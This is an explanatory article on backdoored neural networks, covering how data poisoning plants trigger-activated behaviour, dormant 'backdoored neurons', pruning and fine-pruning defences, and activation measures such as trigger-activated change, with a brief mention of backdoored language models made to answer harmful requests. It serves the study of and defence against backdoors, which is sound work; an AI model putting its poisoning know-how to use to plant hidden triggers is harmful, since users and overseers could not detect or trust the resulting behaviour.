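# Backdoored neurons: units that respond to a trigger and stay quiet on clean inputs

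## Backdoors, neurons and activations

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor whose trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. On ordinary photographs, it told stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart about as well as a network trained without the backdoor. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

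A trigger such as a sticker must change the internal activity of a backdoored network. In many backdoored image classifiers, much of that change appears in a small set of neurons, the network's basic computing units. These neurons, usually called backdoored neurons, stay nearly silent on ordinary inputs and become strongly active when the trigger is present. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, looked for the same pattern in diffusion models, which generate images instead of labelling them. Whether the pattern exists there is hard to establish, partly because it involves three separate claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

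### How training plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the labels on a set of examples. More exactly, the training procedure searches for parameters Θ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label, F_Θ(xᵢ) the network's answer, and L a measure of the distance between answer and label. The sum doesn't distinguish correct labels from false ones, so an attacker who controls the training data can create poisoned training examples by copying some of the images, pasting the trigger onto the copies and giving them false labels. The sum is now smallest for a network that labels plain stop signs "stop" and stickered ones "speed limit". The sticker is the only difference between a stop sign and its poisoned copy, so the network can match both labels only by detecting the sticker.

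The user usually specifies the network's layout, so the attacker has to fit the trigger detector into that network's weights, even though attaching a separate detector would be simpler. Gu and colleagues first tested whether this was possible on handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. Error on images with the pixel, measured against the attacker's labels, never went above 0.09%. Error on images without it rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training set.

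A clean input is an input without the trigger. A poisoned input is an input to the trained network that contains the trigger, so it differs from a poisoned training example even if the two images look alike.

Ordinary testing misses all this because the test images contain no trigger. A user who has downloaded a network, or paid someone else to train one, checks it on images held back from training and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. This test measures clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs that the network labels correctly. The yellow-square classifier's clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network. Its attack success rate, the share of poisoned inputs on which the network does what the attacker wanted, was 90.3%. Clean accuracy fell more on plain speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user with no honestly trained network for comparison would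 have little reason to find 82.9% suspicious.

For attacks meant to cause any wrong answer rather than a specific one, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, define the success rate as 1 − A_poisoned/A_clean, where A_poisoned and A_clean are the network's accuracy on poisoned and clean inputs. Their backdoored sign classifier had a clean accuracy of 85% and an attack success rate of 99.2%, so it labelled fewer than 1% of the triggered signs correctly.

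### Neurons, activations and dormancy

A network consists of layers, and each layer of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers x that the previous layer puts out, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed function φ:

a = φ(wx + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation for that input. The function φ has to be non-linear, because a stack of linear layers can do no more than one linear layer. Image classifiers commonly use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

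Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1, and its weighted sum wx is 3 on a stop sign with a sticker and 0.5 on the same sign without one. With the sticker, the activation is 2. Without it, the neuron computes −0.5, which ReLU changes to zero. The bias sets a threshold, so the neuron outputs zero unless wx is above 1.

Liu and colleagues call a neuron in a ReLU network active if its output is greater than zero and dormant if its output is zero. Zero times any weight is zero, so a dormant neuron passes nothing to the next layer, and for that input the network behaves exactly as if the neuron were missing. In practice, researchers average activations over many inputs, and the average is seldom exactly zero, so they also call a neuron dormant if its average activation on those inputs is close to zero.

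Most layers in an image network are convolutional, which complicates what counts as a neuron. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes φ(wx + b) at every position. The resulting map of values is called an output channel. All the positions in a channel share one filter, so they detect the same feature, such as a sticker, in different parts of the image. It therefore makes more sense to count each channel as one neuron than to count every position. The first layer of the digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked has 16 filters, each of which produces a 24 by 24 map, so it has 16 neurons by this count instead of 9,216. Liu and colleagues count channels, so pruning a neuron in their work means removing one of a layer's output channels.

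Pruning means switching neurons off, either by removing them or by setting their output to zero. Engineers developed it to reduce the computation networks need, since many networks lose little accuracy when a large share of their neurons is removed. Researchers can also use it to test whether a behaviour depends on certain neurons, by switching them off and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

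Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, here on a small set of clean data and usually in smaller steps than the original training. It starts from the network's existing weights, so it takes minutes or hours, while training from scratch can take days. Liu and colleagues point out a weakness of fine-tuning. A neuron that outputs zero on every clean input adds nothing to the error on those inputs, so gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to leave its weights unchanged.

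### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise little by little. The version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced learns this from real images with noise added on purpose. For each training image x₀ the procedure picks a noise level t at random, draws random noise ε, and mixes the two:

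x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows, so x_t is almost the original image at small t and almost pure noise at large t. The network takes x_t and t as input and predicts ε, the noise that was added. Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and ε.

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each denoising step, the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a scaled part of that prediction and adds a little fresh noise, except at the last step. The result is the input to the next step. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and found that large-scale features appeared first in the model's running guess at the final picture, and details last. They numbered the noise levels downwards, from 1,000 to 1. Counting from the noisiest step is easier, because "early" then means early in generation.

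A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step. A neuron that produces one activation map per image in a classifier therefore produces a thousand while a diffusion model generates a single image, and it can be dormant at some steps and active at others.

The predicting network is usually a U-Net. It shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Many of its layers are convolutional, and in those layers a neuron is a channel, as in a classifier.

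Ho and colleagues trained one of their models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. This model is unconditional, meaning that it receives only noise and produces a picture of the kind it was trained on. A text-to-image model also receives a prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which denoises a compressed version of the image and then decompresses the result. A separate text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. These enter the U-Net through cross-attention layers, in which each position of the image draws on the parts of the prompt relevant to it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists about 860 million parameters for the U-Net and 123 million for the text encoder.

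Next to the cross-attention layers, Stable Diffusion's U-Net has feed-forward layers. Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, searched these for neurons tied to particular concepts, such as a painter's style. Leaving out the biases, a feed-forward layer computes

h = σ(W₁z), then W₂h

where z holds the numbers for one position of the image and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. A neuron here is one entry of h. The layer applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron again yields a whole set of values per image. The function σ, however, is GEGLU and not ReLU. GEGLU multiplies two weighted sums of the input, after passing one of them through a smoothed relative of ReLU. Its output can be negative and is rarely exactly zero. "Dormant" then loses its sharp definition and can only mean "small", which leaves open how small. Liu and colleagues had already listed it as a limit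 of their own study that all their networks were convolutional and used ReLU.

An attacker can hide a trigger in an image generator's starting noise or, in a text-to-image model, in the prompt. The attack success rate still applies to these models and is the share of poisoned inputs that produce the image the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy has no exact counterpart because a picture has no single correct label, so researchers instead measure image quality and how well the image fits the prompt.

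### Dormancy, high activation and dependence

The dormancy claim is that certain neurons have zero or near-zero activation on clean inputs, which anyone with the network and some clean data can check. The high-activation claim is that the same neurons respond strongly to poisoned inputs, and checking this requires the trigger or a good guess at it. The dependence claim is that the backdoor works through these few neurons and fails without them. Activation records cannot establish dependence, so testing it requires switching the neurons off and running the poisoned inputs again.

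In a made-up network with two neurons, A and B, one of the claims can be true while another is false. Suppose every picture shows a stop sign, and the network outputs "speed limit" when the two activations add up to more than 5 and "stop" otherwise.

| Case | A: clean → poisoned | B: clean → poisoned | Poisoned input with A pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 0 → 10 | 2 → 2 | "stop" |
| Two copies | 0 → 10 | 0 → 10 | "speed limit" |
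| Stronger response | 4 → 8 | 0 → 0 | "stop" |

With a single detector, all three claims hold for A. It is dormant on clean inputs and highly active on poisoned ones, and pruning it removes the backdoor without harming performance on clean inputs. With two copies, A has the same activations, but pruning it leaves the backdoor in place because B is enough on its own. Pruning both would remove the backdoor. With a hundred copies, each would still be dormant on clean inputs and highly active on poisoned ones, but the backdoor would not depend on any small set of them.

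In the case of the stronger response, the backdoor depends on neuron A even though A is not dormant on clean inputs. A activates on every stop sign, and the trigger doubles its activation. A search for dormant neurons would miss A and select B, which is dormant on every input and plays no part in the backdoor.

A trigger can also work by silencing a neuron. The rule could instead be that the network answers "stop" as long as B is above 1, with B at 6 on clean inputs and 0 on poisoned ones. The backdoor would then depend entirely on B, even though B is active on clean inputs and silent on poisoned ones. Pruning B would make the network misread every stop sign, with or without a sticker. Liu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a real network could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate, or could depend on how strongly neurons respond rather than on which ones respond.

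Research on networks without backdoors gives some reason to expect such gaps between a unit's activation and the network's dependence on it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared how selectively a unit responds to one class of image with how much removing that unit reduces the network's accuracy. In its CIFAR-10 networks the two were negatively correlated (a rank correlation of −0.428). The correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. This is only a warning for backdoored networks, because a trigger is not a class, and training on poisoned examples may well produce more specialised neurons than ordinary training does.

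There is also some evidence of duplication outside made-up examples. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier experiments in which removing two neurons together often had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that redundancy across units can make it hard to interpret studies that remove one unit at a time. Someone who prunes each neuron on its own, and sees the backdoor attack survive each time, may therefore wrongly rule out two neurons that together carry it.

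## First evidence that triggers activate dormant neurons

When Gu and colleagues introduced their attack in 2017, they also looked inside the networks they had backdoored. They began with two digit classifiers that output the next digit up whenever the trigger was present. The trigger was a single pixel in one classifier and a small pattern of bright pixels in the other. In the first layer of both networks, they found filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. They took this as a hint that deeper layers would represent the trigger in only a few neurons, and tested this on traffic signs.

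### The last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the signs and their stickers appear in photographs at many sizes and angles. The networks might instead build a trigger detector over several layers, as image networks build complex shapes from edges and patches of colour. Gu and colleagues therefore examined the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, in a network that gave signs with a sticker a random wrong label. Its accuracy was 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on signs with the trigger.

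They averaged the layer's activations over clean images and over poisoned images, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of neurons stood out. By their account, these neurons are active if and only if the trigger is present, and the trigger doesn't affect the others. Readers have to judge this by eye from a set of plots, because the paper doesn't count the neurons in the three groups or give a threshold for calling a neuron active. Averaging can also hide a neuron that responds strongly to a few clean signs. Still, the plots support the claims that, in this one network, these neurons stay quiet on clean images and activate strongly on poisoned ones.

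The next experiment changed the strength of these neurons during transfer learning, in which a user adapts a trained network to a related task. Here the user keeps the convolutional layers of the American traffic-sign network and trains new final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. This leaves the neurons from the three groups unchanged, and they still responded to the trigger on Swedish signs. The adapted network correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from an American network without the backdoor.

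Gu and colleagues then multiplied the input weights of these neurons by a factor k before the adaptation, expecting the trigger to do more damage.

| Factor k | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger became more harmful, so these neurons influence the network's outputs. But clean accuracy also fell, by 15.5 percentage points at the highest setting, which is odd for neurons that are supposed to be inactive on clean images.

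This may be because the experiment scaled the input weights but not the bias, which lowers the threshold at which a neuron becomes active. For example, a neuron with a bias of −1 and a weighted sum of 0.5 on a clean sign outputs zero in the original network. In the strengthened network, where its input weights are multiplied by 10, the weighted sum is 5 and the neuron outputs 4. Some of the neurons may instead have been slightly active on Swedish signs in the original network, and the published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

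Strengthening a neuron shows that it can affect the answer, but not that the backdoor would fail without it. As a security measure, Gu and colleagues suggested looking for parts of a network that are never active during validation and inspecting what they do. A year later, two of those three researchers, joined by Kang Liu, tried removing those inactive parts.

### Pruning the neurons that clean inputs leave silent

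Liu and colleagues rebuilt three attacks from earlier papers. One targeted a face-recognition network that had to tell 1,283 people apart, with 100 images of each. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, and the network was meant to identify anyone wearing them as one chosen person. They planted the backdoor by superimposing the sunglasses on the faces of 180 people in the training set. The finished network had a clean accuracy of 97.8% and an attack success rate of 100%.

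The speech network recognised spoken digits, and a noise pattern in the recording made it answer with the next digit up. Its training set had 3,000 clean recordings and 300 poisoned ones. Clean accuracy was 99%, but the attack worked only 77% of the time. The third network was the traffic-sign classifier with the Post-it trigger. It was trained on a poisoned copy of each of its 6,889 training images, and each copy had a random wrong label.

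They found the same pattern in the face and speech networks as in the earlier traffic-sign network. Their plot of average activations in the face network's last convolutional layer shows a group of neurons that are silent on clean faces but clearly active on faces with the sunglasses.

They then turned this observation into a defence for someone who has clean validation data but doesn't know the trigger:

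1. Run the clean data through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Prune the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure clean accuracy again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until clean accuracy falls below a limit chosen beforehand.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer. Later layers represent features with fewer neurons, so removing one there changes the network's behaviour more.

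As the defender prunes more neurons, clean accuracy and attack success go through roughly three phases. At first both stay flat, because the removed neurons are active on neither clean nor poisoned inputs. Then the defender removes neurons that the trigger activates but clean inputs do not, and attack success drops sharply while clean accuracy holds. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons needed for accuracy on clean inputs, and stops when clean accuracy begins to fall.

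When pruning stopped at a loss of 4% in clean accuracy, attack success had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. (The paper's starting values for faces and signs differ by about a point between passages.) The 35% overstates the backdoor's remaining effect, because any wrong answer counts as a success in the traffic-sign attack, and even a network without a backdoor makes some extra mistakes when there is a sticker on the sign. In the 2017 experiments, adding the sticker lowered the accuracy of the network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%, which is an attack success of about 9% by the same formula.

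The sharp drop came only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were removed, but most of those neurons may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. In a layer of 100 neurons, for example, 65 might be silent on every input, 10 might respond only to the trigger, and 25 might be active on clean inputs. If pruning happens to remove the 65 silent neurons first and the 10 trigger neurons next, the attack survives until 65% of the layer is gone and fails by 75%. The width of the steep part of the curve is therefore a better guide to how many neurons carry the backdoor than the point where it begins.

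The late drop also leaves it unclear how dormant the backdoored neurons were. If they and the idle neurons all averaged exactly zero on clean data, the ranking could not separate them, and pruning would remove both kinds in random order, so the attack would lose neurons from the start. Either the backdoored neurons had small but non-zero averages on clean inputs, and so were pruned later, or enough of them were redundant that the attack kept working until most were gone. The curves are compatible with both explanations.

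Pruning adds evidence that the backdoor depends on these neurons, which the activation plots could not test. With the neurons removed, the attack mostly fails while the network still handles clean inputs. General damage is a poor explanation, since pruning a large part of the layer in the flat first phase did not weaken the attack. But pruning was cumulative, so the curves only show dependence on the full set of neurons removed up to the drop. They don't show whether the neurons removed in the steep part could carry the backdoor by themselves. Testing that would mean pruning only those neurons and leaving the idle ones in place.

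### Spare capacity

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to spare capacity. A network that learns a second behaviour without getting worse at the first must have had room for it. On this view, training on poisoned examples makes use of neurons that the ordinary task would have left idle.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, express the idea mathematically as memorization capacity, which they define for problems with two labels. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs that never occur in the real data and can be given any combination of labels. For every such combination, some classifier of the permitted kind must give the chosen labels to those sets and still agree, with probability 1 on real data, with a classifier that labels all realistic inputs correctly.

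They prove that an attack meeting their definition of success is possible if this capacity is at least one for the sets that the attacker's triggers can produce, and impossible if it is zero. When an attack is possible, the number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't depend on how much clean data the learner collects, so the poisoned share of the training set can be tiny.

A linear classifier makes this concrete. Suppose every input has three coordinates, and the third is always zero in real data. The classifier computes

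sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

On real data, w₃ has no effect on the answer, so training on clean inputs does not constrain it. An attacker can set x₃ to 1 as a trigger, and training on poisoned examples will make w₃ large enough to decide the label. In general, if the real data fill only s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. The 2017 digit attack is close to this case, since its corner pixel, which is always dark in real images, corresponds to x₃.

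Capacity for a backdoor can come from flexibility in the learner's rules as well as from unused inputs. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, suppose the correct rule changes its answer s times along the line, and the learner may use rules that change it up to d times. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. The difference is halved because an isolated exception requires two changes, one into it and one out of it. They also show that the capacity is zero if the classifier can only cut space with a flat boundary through the origin and the real data reach every part of a convex region.

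Experiments on network size support the same conclusion. *Attack of the Tails* (2020), a study of backdoors in networks that many users train jointly, varied the width of one network's embedding and hidden layers from 25 to 200. It found that the backdoor was easy to insert at widths of 100 and above and harder below that. Narrow networks were also worse at their main task, so defending a network by shrinking it until no backdoor fits would reduce its performance.

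Spare capacity makes a backdoor possible, but it doesn't explain why the backdoor should sit in dormant neurons. In the theorems, capacity is a property of a whole class of functions, and a network could compute the same function with a few dedicated neurons or with small changes to all of them. Ordinary training seems to have put the backdoor in dormant neurons in these three cases, but Liu and colleagues also trained networks in which clean and poisoned inputs activate the same neurons.

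### Why fine-tuning might leave a backdoor in place

A short calculation makes precise the argument that fine-tuning leaves dormant neurons unchanged. Take a neuron with activation a = φ(wx + b), where φ is ReLU, and let v be the weight that carries a into the weighted sum s of a neuron in the next layer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the error L, and the two gradients are

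∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · φ′(wx + b) · x

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) · a

When wx + b is negative, ReLU outputs a constant zero, so the activation a and the derivative φ′ are both zero. The gradients for the weights into and out of the neuron are then zero, and these weights keep their values from the attacker's training. In a convolutional layer, this holds only if the neuron is inactive at every position of every clean image.

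Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason why fine-tuning doesn't always work on backdoored networks. Their own results are mixed:

| Network | Attack success, no defence | After pruning alone | After fine-tuning alone | After pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign network fits the prediction that the backdoor should survive fine-tuning. In the speech network, fine-tuning removed almost half of the attack's success. In the face network, whose plot clearly shows the silent neurons, fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely with no loss of clean accuracy, which contradicts the prediction.

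The face result has at least two possible explanations, neither of which the paper tests. The neurons may have been only nearly silent on clean faces, in which case they did receive some gradient. The late drop in the pruning curves would fit that. Or fine-tuning may have broken the backdoor by changing neurons in earlier layers. The argument covers only the weights directly attached to a dormant neuron, and earlier neurons are active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning can change them. After enough change, the sunglasses may no longer produce the signal that used to activate the backdoored neurons.

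The amount of poisoned data could also matter. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) found that when 10% of the training data was poisoned, the network's representations of clean and poisoned inputs were clearly separate, and retraining only the final classifier was enough to remove the backdoor. At 1%, the representations were tangled together and this no longer worked. But the amount of poison doesn't explain why fine-tuning helped some of the three 2018 networks more than others. It helped the traffic-sign network least, even though poisoned examples made up half of that network's training set. They made up about 9% of the speech training set, and 14% of the people in the face data wore the sunglasses.

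Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* by measuring gradients. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a trigger called Blended, which mixes a whole second image faintly into the picture. Fine-tuning for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data only reduced attack success from 97.7% to 82.2%. They ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much the trigger changes their activation, and computed each neuron's gradient on a batch of 256 clean images at the start of fine-tuning.

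Gradients were tiny throughout the layer, with no significant difference between the neurons most and least affected by the trigger. This contradicts the missing-gradient argument, which predicts smaller gradients in the most affected neurons. Zhu and colleagues give a simpler explanation. The network already fits its clean training data well, so fine-tuning on more data like it barely changes any neuron, backdoored or not. The result comes from one network and one attack, but it shows that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning without any special protection for the neurons that carry it.

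*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) gives a similar explanation based on four other attacks. Even after fine-tuning on all the available clean data, the networks tended to stay in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", so a shortage of examples was not the cause. In this range of weights, the error on clean inputs is low, but the network still gives poisoned inputs the attacker's labels. Fine-tuning lowers only the clean error, so little pushes the weights out.

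How well fine-tuning works also depends heavily on the trigger. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the same procedure cut the success rate of a BadNets-style patch from 93.8% to 1.7%, but that of an attack called LF only from 99.1% to 93.9%. The 2017 and 2018 work was mostly about patches. If patches reliably led to neurons that clean data cannot activate, fine-tuning should have worked poorly against the BadNets-style patch.

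In speech recognition, however, Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that backdoored neurons had larger gradients on most clean recordings than neurons that served only the clean task. They call a neuron backdoored if pruning it makes the network worse at following the trigger and better on clean inputs, regardless of the neuron's activation. Removing a neuron normally changes the answers on clean inputs only if the neuron is active on them, so these neurons are probably not dormant. The result doesn't contradict the calculus above, but it suggests that a backdoor can depend on neurons that are active on clean inputs.

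### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues recommend fine-pruning, which prunes the network and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes the neurons that are quiet on clean inputs, including those that fine-tuning might not change. Fine-tuning then restores clean accuracy lost to pruning and weakens whatever remains of the backdoor. The last column of the table above gives the results. Clean accuracy was 97.8% for faces, 98.8% for speech and 87.3% for traffic signs, in each case either above that of the undefended network or within 0.2 percentage points of it.

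The gain over pruning alone is largest for speech, where attack success fell from 13% to 2%. For traffic signs it fell only from 35% to 28.8%, so a good part of the attack survived both pruning and fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning settles into a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor, and that they have no guarantee against this. They suggest, as one remedy, adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would remove the backdoor, but the defender would then be more or less training from scratch.

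Researchers still use the pruning step to test new attacks. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) applies it to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The paper ranks the neurons of one layer by their average firing rate on 2,000 clean samples, then prunes them from the quietest up, about 1% of the layer at a time, until clean accuracy has fallen 4 points. It omits fine-tuning so that any remaining attack success shows that the backdoor survived pruning alone.

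The face result did not hold when the network was trained differently. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) searched over training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and retrained the sunglasses backdoor with different ones. Clean faces then also activated the neurons that responded to the sunglasses. Fine-pruning reduced attack success from almost 100% to 96%, with clean accuracy at 97.2%. The trigger and the task were the same as in 2018, so whether the backdoor ended up in dormant neurons depended at least partly on how the attacker trained the network.

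## How activations on clean and poisoned inputs are compared

Gu and colleagues identified their three groups of neurons from plots of average activations. A plot can show that a neuron goes from silent to strongly active, but comparing neurons, layers or networks requires a number for each neuron. Researchers use several such measures, and the choice of measure can change which neurons rank as most responsive to a trigger.

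### From images to a ranking of neurons

The usual comparison requires the network, some clean images and the trigger:

1. Copy each clean image and add the trigger to the copy.
2. Run both versions through the network and record the output of one layer. Each channel produces one map of values for the clean image and another for the poisoned one.
3. Reduce each map to a single number, such as its average value.
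4. Average that number over all the clean images, and separately over all the poisoned ones.
5. Subtract the clean average from the poisoned one and rank the neurons by the result.

Pairing the images keeps their content the same in the clean and poisoned sets. Without pairing, the poisoned set might contain more speed-limit signs than the clean set, and a neuron that detects digits would look like a backdoored neuron. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) pairs inputs for the same reason in language models, where the prompt itself affects the activations and can hide or imitate the effect of the trigger.

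There are four common ways to reduce a map to a number. For a map with n positions and values a₁ to aₙ, they are:

mean activation = (a₁ + … + aₙ) / n

L1 norm = |a₁| + … + |aₙ|

L2 norm = √(a₁² + … + aₙ²)

L-infinity norm = the largest of |a₁|, …, |aₙ|

After a ReLU no value is negative, so the L1 norm is n times the mean, and both give the same ranking within a layer. The L2 norm gives large values more weight. The L-infinity norm keeps only the largest value.

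The table applies these norms to four made-up channels with four positions each. The last two columns subtract the clean map from the poisoned one, then reduce the difference to a single number.

| Channel | Clean map → poisoned map | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | L2 norm of the difference | Mean signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | (3, 0, 0, 4) → (0, 3, 4, 0) | 7 → 7 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 7.07 | 0 |
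| Local peak | (2, 2, 2, 2) → (2, 2, 2, 6) | 8 → 12 | 4 → 6.93 | 2 → 6 | 4 | +1 |
| Dormant | (0, 0, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 0, 6) | 0 → 6 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 6 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Silenced | (0, 0, 0, 6) → (0, 0, 0, 0) | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 6 | −1.5 |

### A difference of norms is not the norm of a difference

The trigger changes the shifting channel at every position, but the channel's L2 norm is 5 on both the clean and poisoned inputs, so the difference of norms is 0. Subtracting the maps first gives (−3, 3, 4, −4), whose L2 norm is √50, or about 7.07. Ranking by difference of norms would group this channel with those the trigger doesn't affect, while ranking by norm of the difference would put it at the top of the table.

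The right ranking depends on the claim being tested. The high-activation claim is that a neuron becomes more active overall, which a difference of norms measures. The norm of a difference measures how much the trigger changes the activation map, even if it only moves or removes activity.

For a clean map a and a poisoned map b, the two quantities obey

| ‖b‖ − ‖a‖ | ≤ ‖b − a‖

so the norm of the difference is never the smaller one. If the channel is completely dormant on the clean image, a is zero everywhere and both sides equal ‖b‖. The choice between them therefore makes no difference for a neuron that is exactly silent on clean inputs, and can make a large one for every other neuron.

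### Trigger-activated change

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced a measure of this second kind, called trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel k of layer l and a set D of clean images, it is

TAC = (1/|D|) · Σ ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖₂

where the sum runs over the images x in D, T(x) is the same image with the trigger, and F gives the channel's map. They computed it for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which they had trained on CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger. In some layers, a few channels had a far higher TAC than the rest, and Zheng and colleagues considered these the likely backdoor channels. A defender can't compute TAC because it requires the trigger, so their defence estimates it from the weights.

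In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) use a later version of TAC that keeps the sign. They define the TAC of a neuron f as the average of f(T(x)) − f(x) over the clean images. They apply it mainly to the layer just before the final classification, where each neuron outputs a single number, so no norm is needed. Keeping the sign lets them estimate the layer's output for a poisoned image by adding each neuron's TAC to its output for the clean image. From that, they estimate the network's answer.

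Apart from the norm, the versions give the same result for a neuron that the trigger makes more active on every image, but not for one that the trigger silences. The 2022 formula gives both the dormant and silenced channels in the table a TAC of 6, while the 2025 formula gives them opposite signs. The results also differ when the trigger's effect varies between images. If the trigger raises a neuron's output by 4 on half the images and lowers it by 4 on the other half, the signed average is 0, while the 2022 formula gives 4.

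Measurements also differ in whether they are taken before or after the ReLU. Zheng and colleagues call TAC a change in activation, but in their notation F ends with the layer's weighted sum, before the ReLU. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −5 on a clean image and −1 with the trigger. Its TAC is 4 by their formula, but the neuron outputs zero both times after the ReLU. Studies of dormant neurons should therefore measure TAC after the ReLU.

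A high trigger-activated change (TAC) doesn't show that a neuron is dormant on clean inputs. A neuron whose activation rises from 4 on clean inputs to 8 on poisoned ones has the same TAC as one that rises from 0 to 4. Anyone reporting TAC should therefore also give the clean activation.

The signed changes of all neurons in a layer also form a vector, whose direction can be compared between triggers. A norm would discard this direction. The 2026 paper by Iwahana and colleagues compares these directions in language models with two backdoors each, both meant to make the model answer harmful requests. For two triggers of the same type, such as two inserted strings, the cosine similarity of the vectors was 0.8 to 1.0 from the middle layers onwards (1 means the same direction). The paper notes that this may partly reflect the similar answers that the backdoors produce.

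### Why a small trigger stands out in the L-infinity norm

In the local-peak channel, the trigger raises one position from 2 to 6 and leaves the other three unchanged. The L1 norm grows by a factor of 1.5, the L2 norm by about 1.73 and the L-infinity norm by 3. The gap is much wider on maps of realistic size. If a 24 by 24 map has the value 2 everywhere and the trigger raises one position to 6, the L1 norm grows by 0.35% and the L2 norm by 0.7%, while the L-infinity norm still triples, because it depends only on the largest value and the other two norms include all 576 positions.

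This advantage appears only when the increase is measured as a ratio, since the L1 and L-infinity norms of the local-peak channel both rise by 4 in absolute terms. It also disappears if the trigger affects the whole map. For example, all three norms grow by half when the map changes from (2, 2, 2, 2) to (3, 3, 3, 3).

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in image pixels when they compared ten backdoor attacks in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch changed an image by 13.2 in the L1 norm and 0.81 in the L-infinity norm. The Blended trigger, which faintly covers the whole image, changed it by 230 and 0.19 respectively, so which trigger is larger depends on the norm. These figures don't carry over directly to activations, because each position in a deep layer draws on a large part of the image, and a small patch can affect many positions.

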